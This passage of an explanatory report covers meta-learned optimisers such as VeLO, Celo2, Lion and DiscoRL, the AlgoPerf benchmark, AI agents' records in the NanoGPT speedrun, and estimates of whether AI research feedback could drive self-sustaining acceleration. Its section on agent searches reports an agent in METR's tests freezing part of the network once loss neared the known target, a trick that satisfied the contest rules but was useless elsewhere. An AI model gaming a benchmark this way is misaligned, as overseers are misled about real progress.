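The outer loop could instead calculate the slope exactly, by tracing the effect of p through every inner step. But if each step magnifies a change by 10 percent, the change is 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and real training runs last for thousands. Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, compares this to the butterfly effect and argues that the calculated slope is useless after a certain number of steps. Many projects therefore use evolution strategies, which nudge all the parameters at random, run the training and move p towards the nudges that helped. This avoids the compounding, but Yom shows that the progress from each random nudge shrinks in proportion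 to the number of parameters, so researchers have a good reason to keep their rules small.

The toy example also shows why a learned rule can fail on new tasks. If the outer loop keeps going, it arrives at p = 0.5, which solves the task in a single step. But if the same rule is used to minimise 3w², whose gradient is 6w, the weight goes from 1 to −2 and then to 4, and the loss rises from 3 to 48. Meta-training on both tasks would have produced a step size of about 0.21, which leaves a loss of 0.11 on the first task and 0.02 on the second. Meta-training on a wider range of tasks makes a rule less likely to fail on new ones, but the outer loop takes longer and the rule does worse on any one task.

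### Searching for architectures

The outer loop can also change the network's architecture instead of the update rule. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, trained one network to write descriptions of other networks. A program built and trained each proposed network, then used its accuracy as a reward, so the first network became more likely to propose designs similar to the accurate ones.

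A search of this kind contributed to EfficientNet's 1.8-fold saving in training compute over ShuffleNet in Hernandez and Brown's comparison, but a single search gives only one such gain. Exponential growth would require repeated searches, each improving on the previous design by a similar factor.

### VeLO, trained on thousands of chips

Researchers have used computers to search for better update rules since the 1990s, according to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023). In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM as the update rule and applied it to each weight separately. Because the same small LSTM handles every weight, such a rule can in principle train networks of any size.

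The largest attempt so far is Google's VeLO. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) split its update rule into two levels because the calculation for each weight runs at every step and so has to be tiny. For each matrix of weights, an LSTM takes in a summary of the gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It then sets the parameters of a much smaller network, with two layers of four units, which calculates the update for each weight in the matrix.

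Meta-training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs for about four weeks and used around 4,000 TPU-months of compute. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimate in *Celo2* that this was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. The outer loop trained each network to the end before evaluating the rule, and it combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks in each batch. The tasks included training image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimisers.

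Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 new tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They compared it with Adam, the hand-designed optimiser from which AdamW derives, after trying 15 step sizes for Adam on each task. VeLO reached the same loss in fewer steps on every task. Adam needed more than four times as many steps on about half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14 percent. VeLO also learned to start with small steps, enlarge them and shrink them again towards the end, as people do when they set a schedule by hand.

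The advantage disappeared on tasks unlike those in meta-training. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, and few of its training tasks had used networks even a twentieth of that size. It was unstable when training a language model with 8 billion weights, and did worse than an untuned standard optimiser that used a quarter as much text per batch. It also performed worse in runs of more than 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged creature that was meant to learn to walk learned only to stand still.

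Rezk and colleagues then tested VeLO on four tasks from a suite by MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf. They compared it with five hand-designed optimisers in their default settings and found no overall gain in speed. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one task, predicting the properties of molecules. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, although its loss on new images was the lowest. Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because a user has to tell it in advance how long training will last. For some of the targets, overstating or understating this length changed whether VeLO reached them in time.

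The two studies don't fully agree even on individual tasks. When Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on six MLCommons tasks, it lost to Adam only on the molecule task. Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam with 20 trials per task, whereas Rezk and colleagues had not tuned it. A learned optimiser can look good or bad depending on how much the researchers tuned the optimiser it is compared with.

Whether VeLO was worth its cost depends on this dispute. If meta-training costs M and the new rule makes training g times as fast, it pays for itself once people have used it for training that would otherwise have cost:

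M / (1 − 1/g)

Suppose M is ten times the cost of training GPT-3. With a fourfold speedup, VeLO would break even after replacing training that would have cost about 13 times as much as GPT-3's. With a speedup of 1.1, it would have to replace training that would have cost 110 times as much. If VeLO didn't speed up training for the large models that account for most spending, it would never break even on them.

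### Celo2, trained in an afternoon

Moudgil and colleagues showed that a learned optimiser can be meta-trained with far less compute than VeLO. They meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 hours on one GPU by giving it less to learn.

| | VeLO, 2022 | Celo2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours |
| Tasks in meta-training | many kinds of network and data | four small classifiers of 8×8-pixel images |
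| Inner steps before the outer loop updates the rule | a whole training run | 50 |
| Longest inner run in meta-training | 200,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| What the user still sets | length of the run | step size, its schedule and weight decay |
| Large language models | unstable at 8 billion weights | ahead of AdamW at 1.3 billion weights |

VeLO sets both the direction and the size of each step. Celo2 sets only the direction. A fixed formula rescales its output to the same typical size every time, and the user chooses the step size. This removes one way for the rule to fail, because a small image classifier and a large language model may need very different step sizes.

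To save compute, the outer loop updates the rule after every 50 inner steps, then continues with the same half-trained network. Cutting a run short would favour rules that make quick early progress but do badly later, so the method keeps a record of all the random nudges since the run began and uses it to account for how early nudges affect later results.

Randomly rescaling the starting weights of the practice tasks also helped a lot, because it trained the rule on weights up to a thousand times larger or smaller than usual. A test language model ended with a loss of 3.81 with rescaling and 4.42 without it. Making the rule bigger by doubling its units per layer from four to eight lowered the loss from 4.13 to 3.81, but the loss rose slightly again with 16 or 32 units.

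The largest test was a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times the size of the practice tasks, and Celo2 trained it to a lower loss than a well-tuned AdamW. On ImageNet, Celo2 matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO plateaued at much lower scores.

These results are impressive for meta-training that took so little compute, but they are partly due to techniques Celo2 shares with Muon. Celo2 passes its updates through the same mathematical step that Muon uses to even them out across a matrix. It also leaves some weights to AdamW, as Muon leaves them to Adam. Moudgil and colleagues compared the two on a language model with 124 million weights, using a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in the input to the evening-out step, which was the output of Celo2's learned rule instead of a running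 average of past gradients. The final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. On the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to other text, that difference would correspond to about a third of a percent of compute. Celo2's standard version ended at 3.3679, slightly worse than Muon.

The comparison isolates what learning added to the hand-designed parts, which was almost nothing on this model. A tie with Muon is still an achievement for a rule meta-trained only on tiny pictures, and meta-training on language might improve it. The part borrowed from Muon made each training step take about 1.3 times as long as with AdamW, which offsets part of any saving in steps. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam.

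### Lion, an optimiser found by program search

A learned optimiser is a small neural network whose behaviour is hard to explain. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimiser written as a short program that people could read. They started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each round, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and added, deleted or altered one line of the copy. The new program then replaced the oldest one in the population.

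Each candidate trained a small network for up to 20 minutes on one TPU. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten duplicated the calculations of earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. The whole project used about 3,000 TPU-days on chips older than Google's best at the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. Good optimisers are so rare among possible programs that the search had to start from one that people had already found.

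The search also led to what Chen and colleagues call meta-overfitting, in which programs kept improving on the small practice tasks while getting worse on larger ones. In one search this began after only 15 percent of the run. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and kept those that still worked. They also simplified the winning program, which contained an unnecessary arcsine and hyperbolic cosine.

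The result, Lion, is simpler than AdamW. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Lion keeps only the average of the gradient, m, and uses only the sign of its result:

update = step size × sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

Suppose m is −0.02 and the new gradient g is 0.5. The weighted sum is −0.018 + 0.05 = 0.032, which is positive, so Lion lowers the weight by one step. The step would be the same size if the sum were a thousand times larger. Lion also saves memory by keeping one average instead of two.

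Chen and colleagues report that Lion cut the compute for training some image classifiers by a factor of up to five, image generators by up to 2.3 and language models by up to two. On some large datasets of text and captioned images, the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant, and Lion's advantage shrank with small batches. Google has used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search ads. But Lion was one discovery, and its developers do not indicate that repeating the search would produce another improvement of the same size.

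### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. People designed the standard update rules around a few ideas, such as having the agent predict how much reward it will collect. When Oh, Hessel and colleagues began to meta-learn such rules in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), they called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to these ideas.

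Five years later, some of the same researchers at Google DeepMind reported a stronger result in the journal Nature. Their project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a rule called DiscoRL. Each agent makes some extra predictions with no assigned meaning, and a second network, the meta-network, determines what the agent should learn from its predictions and rewards. The meta-network starts random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, share the meta-network, and the outer loop adjusts it to improve their performance. Unlike VeLO and Celo2, DiscoRL computes the slope by tracing effects back through the inner steps, which took considerable engineering to make practical.

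By the end, the extra predictions had come to reflect events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and moments when the agent would become less certain about what to do.

The team first meta-trained a version called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then used it, unchanged, to train agents in two other groups of environments with different images and controls. Adding those groups to the meta-training set produced Disco103. The team tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. According to the team, the rule beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It improved as the environments became more numerous, varied and complex, and as the agents gathered more experience.

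This is the clearest case of meta-learning that improves with more meta-training. DiscoRL also began from a random network, whereas Lion's search had to start from AdamW. But the improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 came from a larger and harder set of environments within one project. It shows what a larger outer loop can achieve, but not how much better an outer loop of the same size will be next year.

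Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that learned rules for reinforcement learning often transfer poorly to new environments. They add that the outer loop takes more compute in reinforcement learning than in other kinds of learning, because every inner run has to simulate an environment.

### How much do optimisers improve under fair comparison?

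*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), by Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, argues that progress on training algorithms had "stalled" because researchers had no convincing way to compare them. It introduces AlgoPerf, a benchmark that fixes the networks, data, targets and hardware. Entrants can change the optimiser, its settings and how training examples are selected. An entry's score depends on how many hours, rather than training steps, it takes to reach the target on each task, so slow calculations lower the score.

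*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which attracted 18 entries from 10 teams. One set of rules gave each entry five attempts per task with different settings. The winner under those rules was a version of Shampoo, a hand-designed optimiser. Shampoo accounts for how the weights in a matrix affect each other, whereas Adam treats each weight separately. The table compares the winner with the baseline, NAdamW, a well-tuned variant of AdamW.

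| Task | Time saved by Shampoo |
|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 31% |
| Reconstructing medical scans | 35% |
| Classifying images, ResNet | neither reached the target reliably |
| Classifying images, transformer | 53% |
| Recognising speech, Conformer | 13% |
| Recognising speech, DeepSpeech | 5% |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 57% |
| Translation | 7% |
| Average | 28% |

A saving of 28 percent means training runs 1.39 times as fast. Shampoo won by being fairly quick on most tasks, though it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight. No entry reached every target. By the published times, picking the fastest entry for each task in advance would save about 42 percent, so there is still room for a better general-purpose optimiser.

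The other set of rules allowed no tuning by hand, which VeLO also aimed to avoid. Schedule-Free AdamW, another hand-designed method, was the only entry to beat the baseline, by 8 percent. On the seven tasks that both could train, it was also about 10 percent faster than the baseline that had five attempts at each task. People had therefore met much of the demand for a tuning-free optimiser without using meta-training.

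The newest idea in the NAdamW baseline dates from 2019, and the winning version of Shampoo from 2023. A 1.39-fold gain over those four years is very roughly 9 percent a year, or a doubling every eight years. The original Shampoo appeared in 2018, so other dates could be chosen, and two points can't establish a trend. But the rate is far below the 1.6-fold yearly improvement in training methods as a whole on small language models. Optimisers are only one part of a training method, and better ones seem to account for a modest share of its progress.

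### What a Moore's law of meta-learning would need

A law at this level would have to describe the quality of the learning rules that machines find. One way to define it is:

G(y, B) = the compute-equivalent gain of the best rule that the methods of year y can find with a meta-training budget B

The gain has to be measured against the same optimiser every year, on the same set of test tasks, and none of those tasks should appear in meta-training. A Moore's law would then mean that G doubles at regular intervals while B stays fixed, and showing this would take many years of measurements.

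If researchers raise B and leave the methods alone, they measure scaling with compute. DiscoRL's improvement is mainly of this kind. When budgets grow every year, scaling is easy to confuse with improvement in the methods. Suppose, as an illustration, that G is proportional to B^0.1. A tenfold larger budget then raises the gain by 26 percent. If developers multiplied their budgets by ten every year, the gain would double every three years without any new ideas, and it would stop growing when the budgets did.

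The step from VeLO to Celo2 is an improvement in methods, since meta-training took less compute and results on large models got better. VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months are about 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 650,000 times what Celo2 used 39 months later. That would mean the compute needed for meta-training halved every two months, and if the pace continued, meta-training would take less than a second by the middle of 2028. But the two rules don't do the same job, because Celo2 leaves the step size to the user and uses parts of Muon. The decline was also uneven. Celo2's predecessor, Celo, already needed only 24 GPU-hours in 2025, so nearly all of the drop came between VeLO and Celo.

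The choice of reference optimiser also makes progress hard to measure. VeLO's 2022 tests compared it with Adam and other hand-designed optimisers of the time, while Celo2's tests also included Muon, which appeared in 2024. If learned rules improve only as fast as hand-designed ones, as the tie between Celo2 and Muon suggests, a curve measured against Adam would credit meta-learning with progress that people made. It is more useful to measure how far learned rules outperform the best hand-designed ones, and so far that lead is small or absent on large language models.

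AlgoPerf comes closest to providing the necessary series because its tasks and hardware are fixed. If MLCommons kept them unchanged for a decade, the yearly winners would show how fast optimisers improve. To measure meta-learning, MLCommons would also have to cap the compute used to find each entry and keep some tasks secret so that nobody could meta-train on them.

Some researchers hope for more than steady doubling, because a better learning rule could help to find the next one. VeLO's practice tasks already included training other learned optimisers. Whether progress speeds up in this way depends on how much better the rules found by a faster search are. Under the illustrative formula above, a rule that makes the outer loop 1.39 times as fast acts like a budget 1.39 times as large, which improves the next rule by only 3 percent. The following round adds 0.3 percent, and the total gain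 never passes 1.44-fold. Growth would continue at the same rate only if G rose in full proportion to B, and nobody has shown anything close to that. Yom describes a bolder idea from the early 1990s, in which a network rewrites its own learning rule as it learns, but says that experiments have not realised it.

The best way to raise G at a fixed budget may be to make more progress with each attempt. Goldie and colleagues found that a language model could discover good reinforcement-learning rules after testing tens of candidates, whereas Lion's search tested tens of thousands. But both searches needed a good existing algorithm to start from.

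## Can AI systems that do AI research keep the gains coming?

AI agents can find real improvements in training methods, but in public tests the gains have been small or have come from recombining known ideas. AI developers report that AI does a growing share of their research. A rough estimate from September 2026 puts the resulting feedback at a little over half the strength needed for progress to speed up by itself. That conclusion changes if algorithms are improving faster than the estimate assumes.

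### How an agent looks for a better training method

A language model can base its proposed changes on what it has learned about existing methods and on the results of earlier attempts, whereas the search that found the optimiser Lion made changes at random. The model edits the training program, runs it and keeps the change if the loss falls, so each attempt starts from the best version so far.

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) splits this loop among four roles. A "theorist" suggests an idea, such as evening out each row of an update. A "designer" turns the idea into several optimisers, written in a small purpose-built programming language. An "engineer" compiles them and uses them to train transformers, and a "reviewer" scores the results and adds them to a shared memory. The compiler rejects faulty programs before training, such as one whose update doesn't fit the shape of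 the weights. If the search keeps failing, the system can add new operations to the language.

The optimiser from this search beat Muon in Li and colleagues' own tests. They chose it using long training runs, because short ones can favour brittle designs. It updates only the weight matrices, and AdamW updates the other parameters.

An AI agent that tries hundreds of changes to a training program will find some that only look good, because two runs of the same program with different random starting weights end with slightly different losses. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes a test that guards against this. The official target was a loss of 3.28, but the company, which trains models and builds research tools, accepted a record only if the loss averaged below 3.27859 over eight runs. A program that only just matched the target would pass by luck about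 once in a thousand tries. Even so, an agent that submitted 650 such programs would have a 48 percent chance of at least one false record.

Agents also find changes that satisfy the rules but are useless elsewhere. In tests by METR (2026), one agent froze part of the network as soon as the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time in that contest, but it depended on knowing the exact target loss.

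### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train one small language model, has a long history of human progress that AI agents can be compared with. By April 2026, four of its records credited an AI system together with a person. METR rated the ideas behind all the records as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthroughs, and rated none of the ideas behind these four as deep.

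One of these systems, Aster, rewrote some of the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations on a GPU. According to *Aster* (2026), it cut the training time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds, a gain of 1.6 percent. Two earlier AI systems had gained 0.9 and 1.3 percent. Another system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a problem people had missed for months.

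METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from four records set with AI. Recent human records were often no deeper, and the teams didn't disclose how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people guided the work. Reports about AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code, have a similar weakness. METR counts AlphaEvolve's speedup of GPU kernels among the anecdotes about what AI can contribute.

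Controlled experiments give better evidence, because the researchers report the budget and the starting point.

| Experiment | Starting point | Budget | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) | 19 past records | about 10 hours per run on eight H100s | at most 20% of the human speedup without hints |
| NanoGPT-Bench, 2026 | five months of human progress | 2.7 days on eight H100s | under 10% of that progress |
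| METR, July 2026 | 85.56 seconds | up to $10,000 per run | about 1.5% faster |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | human record of 2,990 steps | 14,000 GPU-hours in all | 2,930 steps |
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | 3,290 steps | up to 8.7 days per run on eight H200s | 2,726 steps; human record 2,600 |

In the 2025 benchmark, agents had to reproduce improvements that people had already made. Its 6,840 runs covered four language models and several kinds of hint. The most helpful kind was pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English. Agents did worse when they had to build on their own earlier solutions, which a lasting series of gains would require. But the models tested, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The figure for NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the AI company Intology in which agents had no internet access, comes from Prime Intellect's summary.

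METR gave six agents 32 GPUs each and compared them with human researchers by cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress than people would. METR estimated that people need $2,500 of labour to make training 1 percent faster. On that estimate, the horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 percent faster, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which made it about 1 percent faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their programs.

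These horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress. If each 1 percent gain cost people only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The size of the gains is more certain. METR estimates that they equal one or two human contributions, and the contest's maintainer thought only about half to three fifths of the speedup was worth keeping. GPT-5.5's best idea was to reorganise how the program prepares data, which it found by timing each training step. But the maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 also produced about 650 variants that mostly changed a few settings.

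The agents improved quickly at first and then levelled off. METR compares the easy improvements to apples on the lower branches, which are the only ones an agent can reach. Paying an agent to continue, or running it twice, therefore doesn't double the gains, while a person can still make the harder improvements.

### From 2,930 steps to 2,726

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) used a different track of the speedrun, in which contestants change only the optimiser and related settings and try to reach the target loss in the fewest steps. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on this for two weeks in May. They made about 10,000 training runs on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record.

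People still contributed a great deal. Staff intervened about 100 times, sometimes only to check on progress. Claude Code kept declaring the search finished, and in the first round it spent about 22 hours idle, waiting for instructions. Codex rarely stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same settings. Both final versions used Contra-Muon, a human contestant's variant of Muon, and Claude Code found Contra-Muon only after staff had restarted the agent. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

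In the August experiment, Prime Intellect removed the human records. It made 153 runs with 18 models, which had no internet access and started from a tuned version of Muon.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Time to best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
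| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

In May, GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps when it could see people's records. Without them it got down to only 3,234, although it also had much less time. Fable 5, working alone, needed far fewer steps than any agent had in May with help. This is the best public evidence that newer models are better at this kind of research.

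The ranking is less certain than it appears from the final scores. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35 steps that then separated Fable 5 from Opus 5. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Fable 5 gained most of its final lead during its much longer run.

The gain is also modest when expressed as efficiency. Fable 5 reduced the number of steps by 17 percent, which makes training about 1.2 times as efficient if each step takes as long as before. That isn't guaranteed, because the track sets no limit on how long a step may take. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found the same good ideas. The better models retested doubtful results and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed.

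### What AI developers measure in their own research

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI does. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the company sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of work Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings and published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

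When AI does a larger share of the work, speed doesn't rise by the same amount. If Claude freed all the staff time spent on 26 percent of the work, the staff could do 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much. Amdahl's law applies again, with the work people still do as the part that doesn't get faster.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't the same as more research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but this measures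 an input to research rather than its output.

Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the effect of AI at 1.4 to 2 times. People may misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR adds that only 4 of 18 people in an Anthropic survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

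### When would progress speed up by itself?

Better AI makes researchers more productive, and more research makes AI better. That loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up by itself only if each gain in AI's ability raises research output by more than the next gain costs. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities, here called r, e and c:

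r × e × c > 1

The first, r, is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient in the long run when research effort rises by 1 percent. It is lower when ideas get harder to find. The second, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability. The third, c, is the number of capability points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold (a rise of one in its natural logarithm).

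Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on Epoch AI's common scale for benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Epoch AI's data give a c of about 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 only if e is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each point of capability would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

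To estimate the actual figure, they take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8:

e = ln 4 / 16 = 0.09

The product is about 0.56, and they conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. They also think the loops are getting stronger, since a point of capability adds more to research now than it did when early models were of little use to researchers.

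A feedback loop below 1 can still speed up progress. If 1 percent more effort leads to another 0.56 percent, and that to another 0.31 percent, the total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 percent. AI's feedback could make progress about 2.3 times as fast as growth in people and compute would alone. But if people and compute stopped growing, progress would slow down.

The conclusion depends on e and r, which are both uncertain. If AI only doubled productivity, e would be 0.04, far below the threshold. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 essay, and research inputs still triple, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold for e then falls to 0.07, below the estimate of 0.09, and progress would already be speeding up by itself. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, which would lower r and raise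 the threshold again.

The speedrun offers surprising evidence about r. METR roughly estimates that as contestants cut the training time from about three minutes to one and a half, each further 1 percent reduction took about the same amount of human labour. If ideas never got harder to find, even weak feedback from AI would be enough for acceleration. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay constant over a wider range. Contributors to the speedrun said that good ideas were becoming scarcer but that their own tools and intuition had improved.

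Acceleration can also start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two parts that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, improving that part can at most double the efficiency of the whole. Some parts can also improve only so much themselves. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's speed can get at most twice as fast.

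### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli separates AI's research capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Tadepalli makes this distinction because many models of AI progress treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

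Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If it only learns to do more tasks, the same amount of compute has to cover all of them, and no extra AI labour becomes available. Tadepalli gives each condition its own ratio:

efficiency: g / n > 1

capability: (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × n) > 1

Here g, n and h are yearly growth rates, given as natural logarithms.

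| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| g | growth in AI's efficiency on a fixed task | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) |
| n | growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) |
| h | growth in the length of task AI can complete half the time | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) |
| s | share of that growth due to better software | 0.46 |
| k | how quickly the remaining work shrinks as AI handles longer tasks | 1.31 |
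| σ | how easily one research task can make up for another | 0.61 |

With these values, the efficiency ratio is 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition only barely does. A k of 1.31 means that each doubling of task length automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. That value of k comes from 96 tasks in METR's tests, and real research may contain more very long tasks. With a k of 0.52, the lowest Tadepalli considers, each doubling would automate only 30 percent of the remaining work, but the capability ratio would still be about 1.4.

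Tadepalli then drew all six values at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an acceleration, because the ranges reflect only how much published estimates disagree. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the draws. Both conditions held in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

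The relevant efficiency is that of running models, because it determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. Tadepalli's main estimate is based on the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. That estimate covers a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency.

### Could a shortage of compute for experiments stop the loop?

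Tadepalli's calculation counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, but they also need compute to test their ideas. Developers already spend heavily on such experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with nearly all the rest going to experiments. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the agents' costs.

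If each input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes, AI labour with a share of 10 to 30 percent adds little by itself. Doubling it would multiply research output by 2^0.1 to 2^0.3, an increase of 7 to 23 percent. If AI labour can't replace experiments at all, doubling it would add nothing. METR believes its agents ran experiments wastefully, so the true share could be lower.

The problem may be worse for methods whose advantage grows with scale, because small tests can miss that advantage. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can tell whether a change helps a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing beyond a certain point until training runs get larger, no matter how many AI researchers look for them.

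But two leading speedrun contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and contestants commonly tried out ideas on a single GPU. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If good ideas are scarce, an AI that has better ones can make faster progress with the same number of chips.

Better researchers also learn more from each experiment. Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when it compared all the models after the same number of experiments. Some models compared two programs from the same random starting weights, which removes much of the noise and lets an agent detect smaller differences without using more compute. Others tried ideas in small simulations before using a GPU. Kimi K3, for instance, used a simulation to make one of Muon's calculations far more exact, but it had to train a network to find that the loss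 was slightly higher with the new version.

Nobody has a good measurement of how far research labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of the two was inconclusive. The speedrun can't provide one for large models, because a full training run there takes less than two minutes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper first step would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

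## Do the trends last only because more money and more people are put in?

Rising spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of about fivefold. Chips and algorithms would keep improving with constant budgets and staff, but probably more slowly each year. By the best-known estimate, keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

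### Laws of time and laws of effort

Moore's law is a law of time, because it predicts the number of transistors on a chip from the date alone. A law of effort predicts progress from what people put in, such as money, labour or production. The best-known example is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It says that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

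cost = B × X^(-w)

X is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. If w is 0.32, each doubling of X cuts the cost by about 20 percent, because 2^(-0.32) is about 0.8. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

In the same form, Moore's law says that cost falls exponentially with time t:

cost = A × e^(-m × t)

If cumulative production also grows exponentially, at a rate g, then cost falls at a rate of w × g under Wright's law. This equals m, the rate under Moore's law, when w = m / g, so nobody can then use the cost data to tell the two laws apart.

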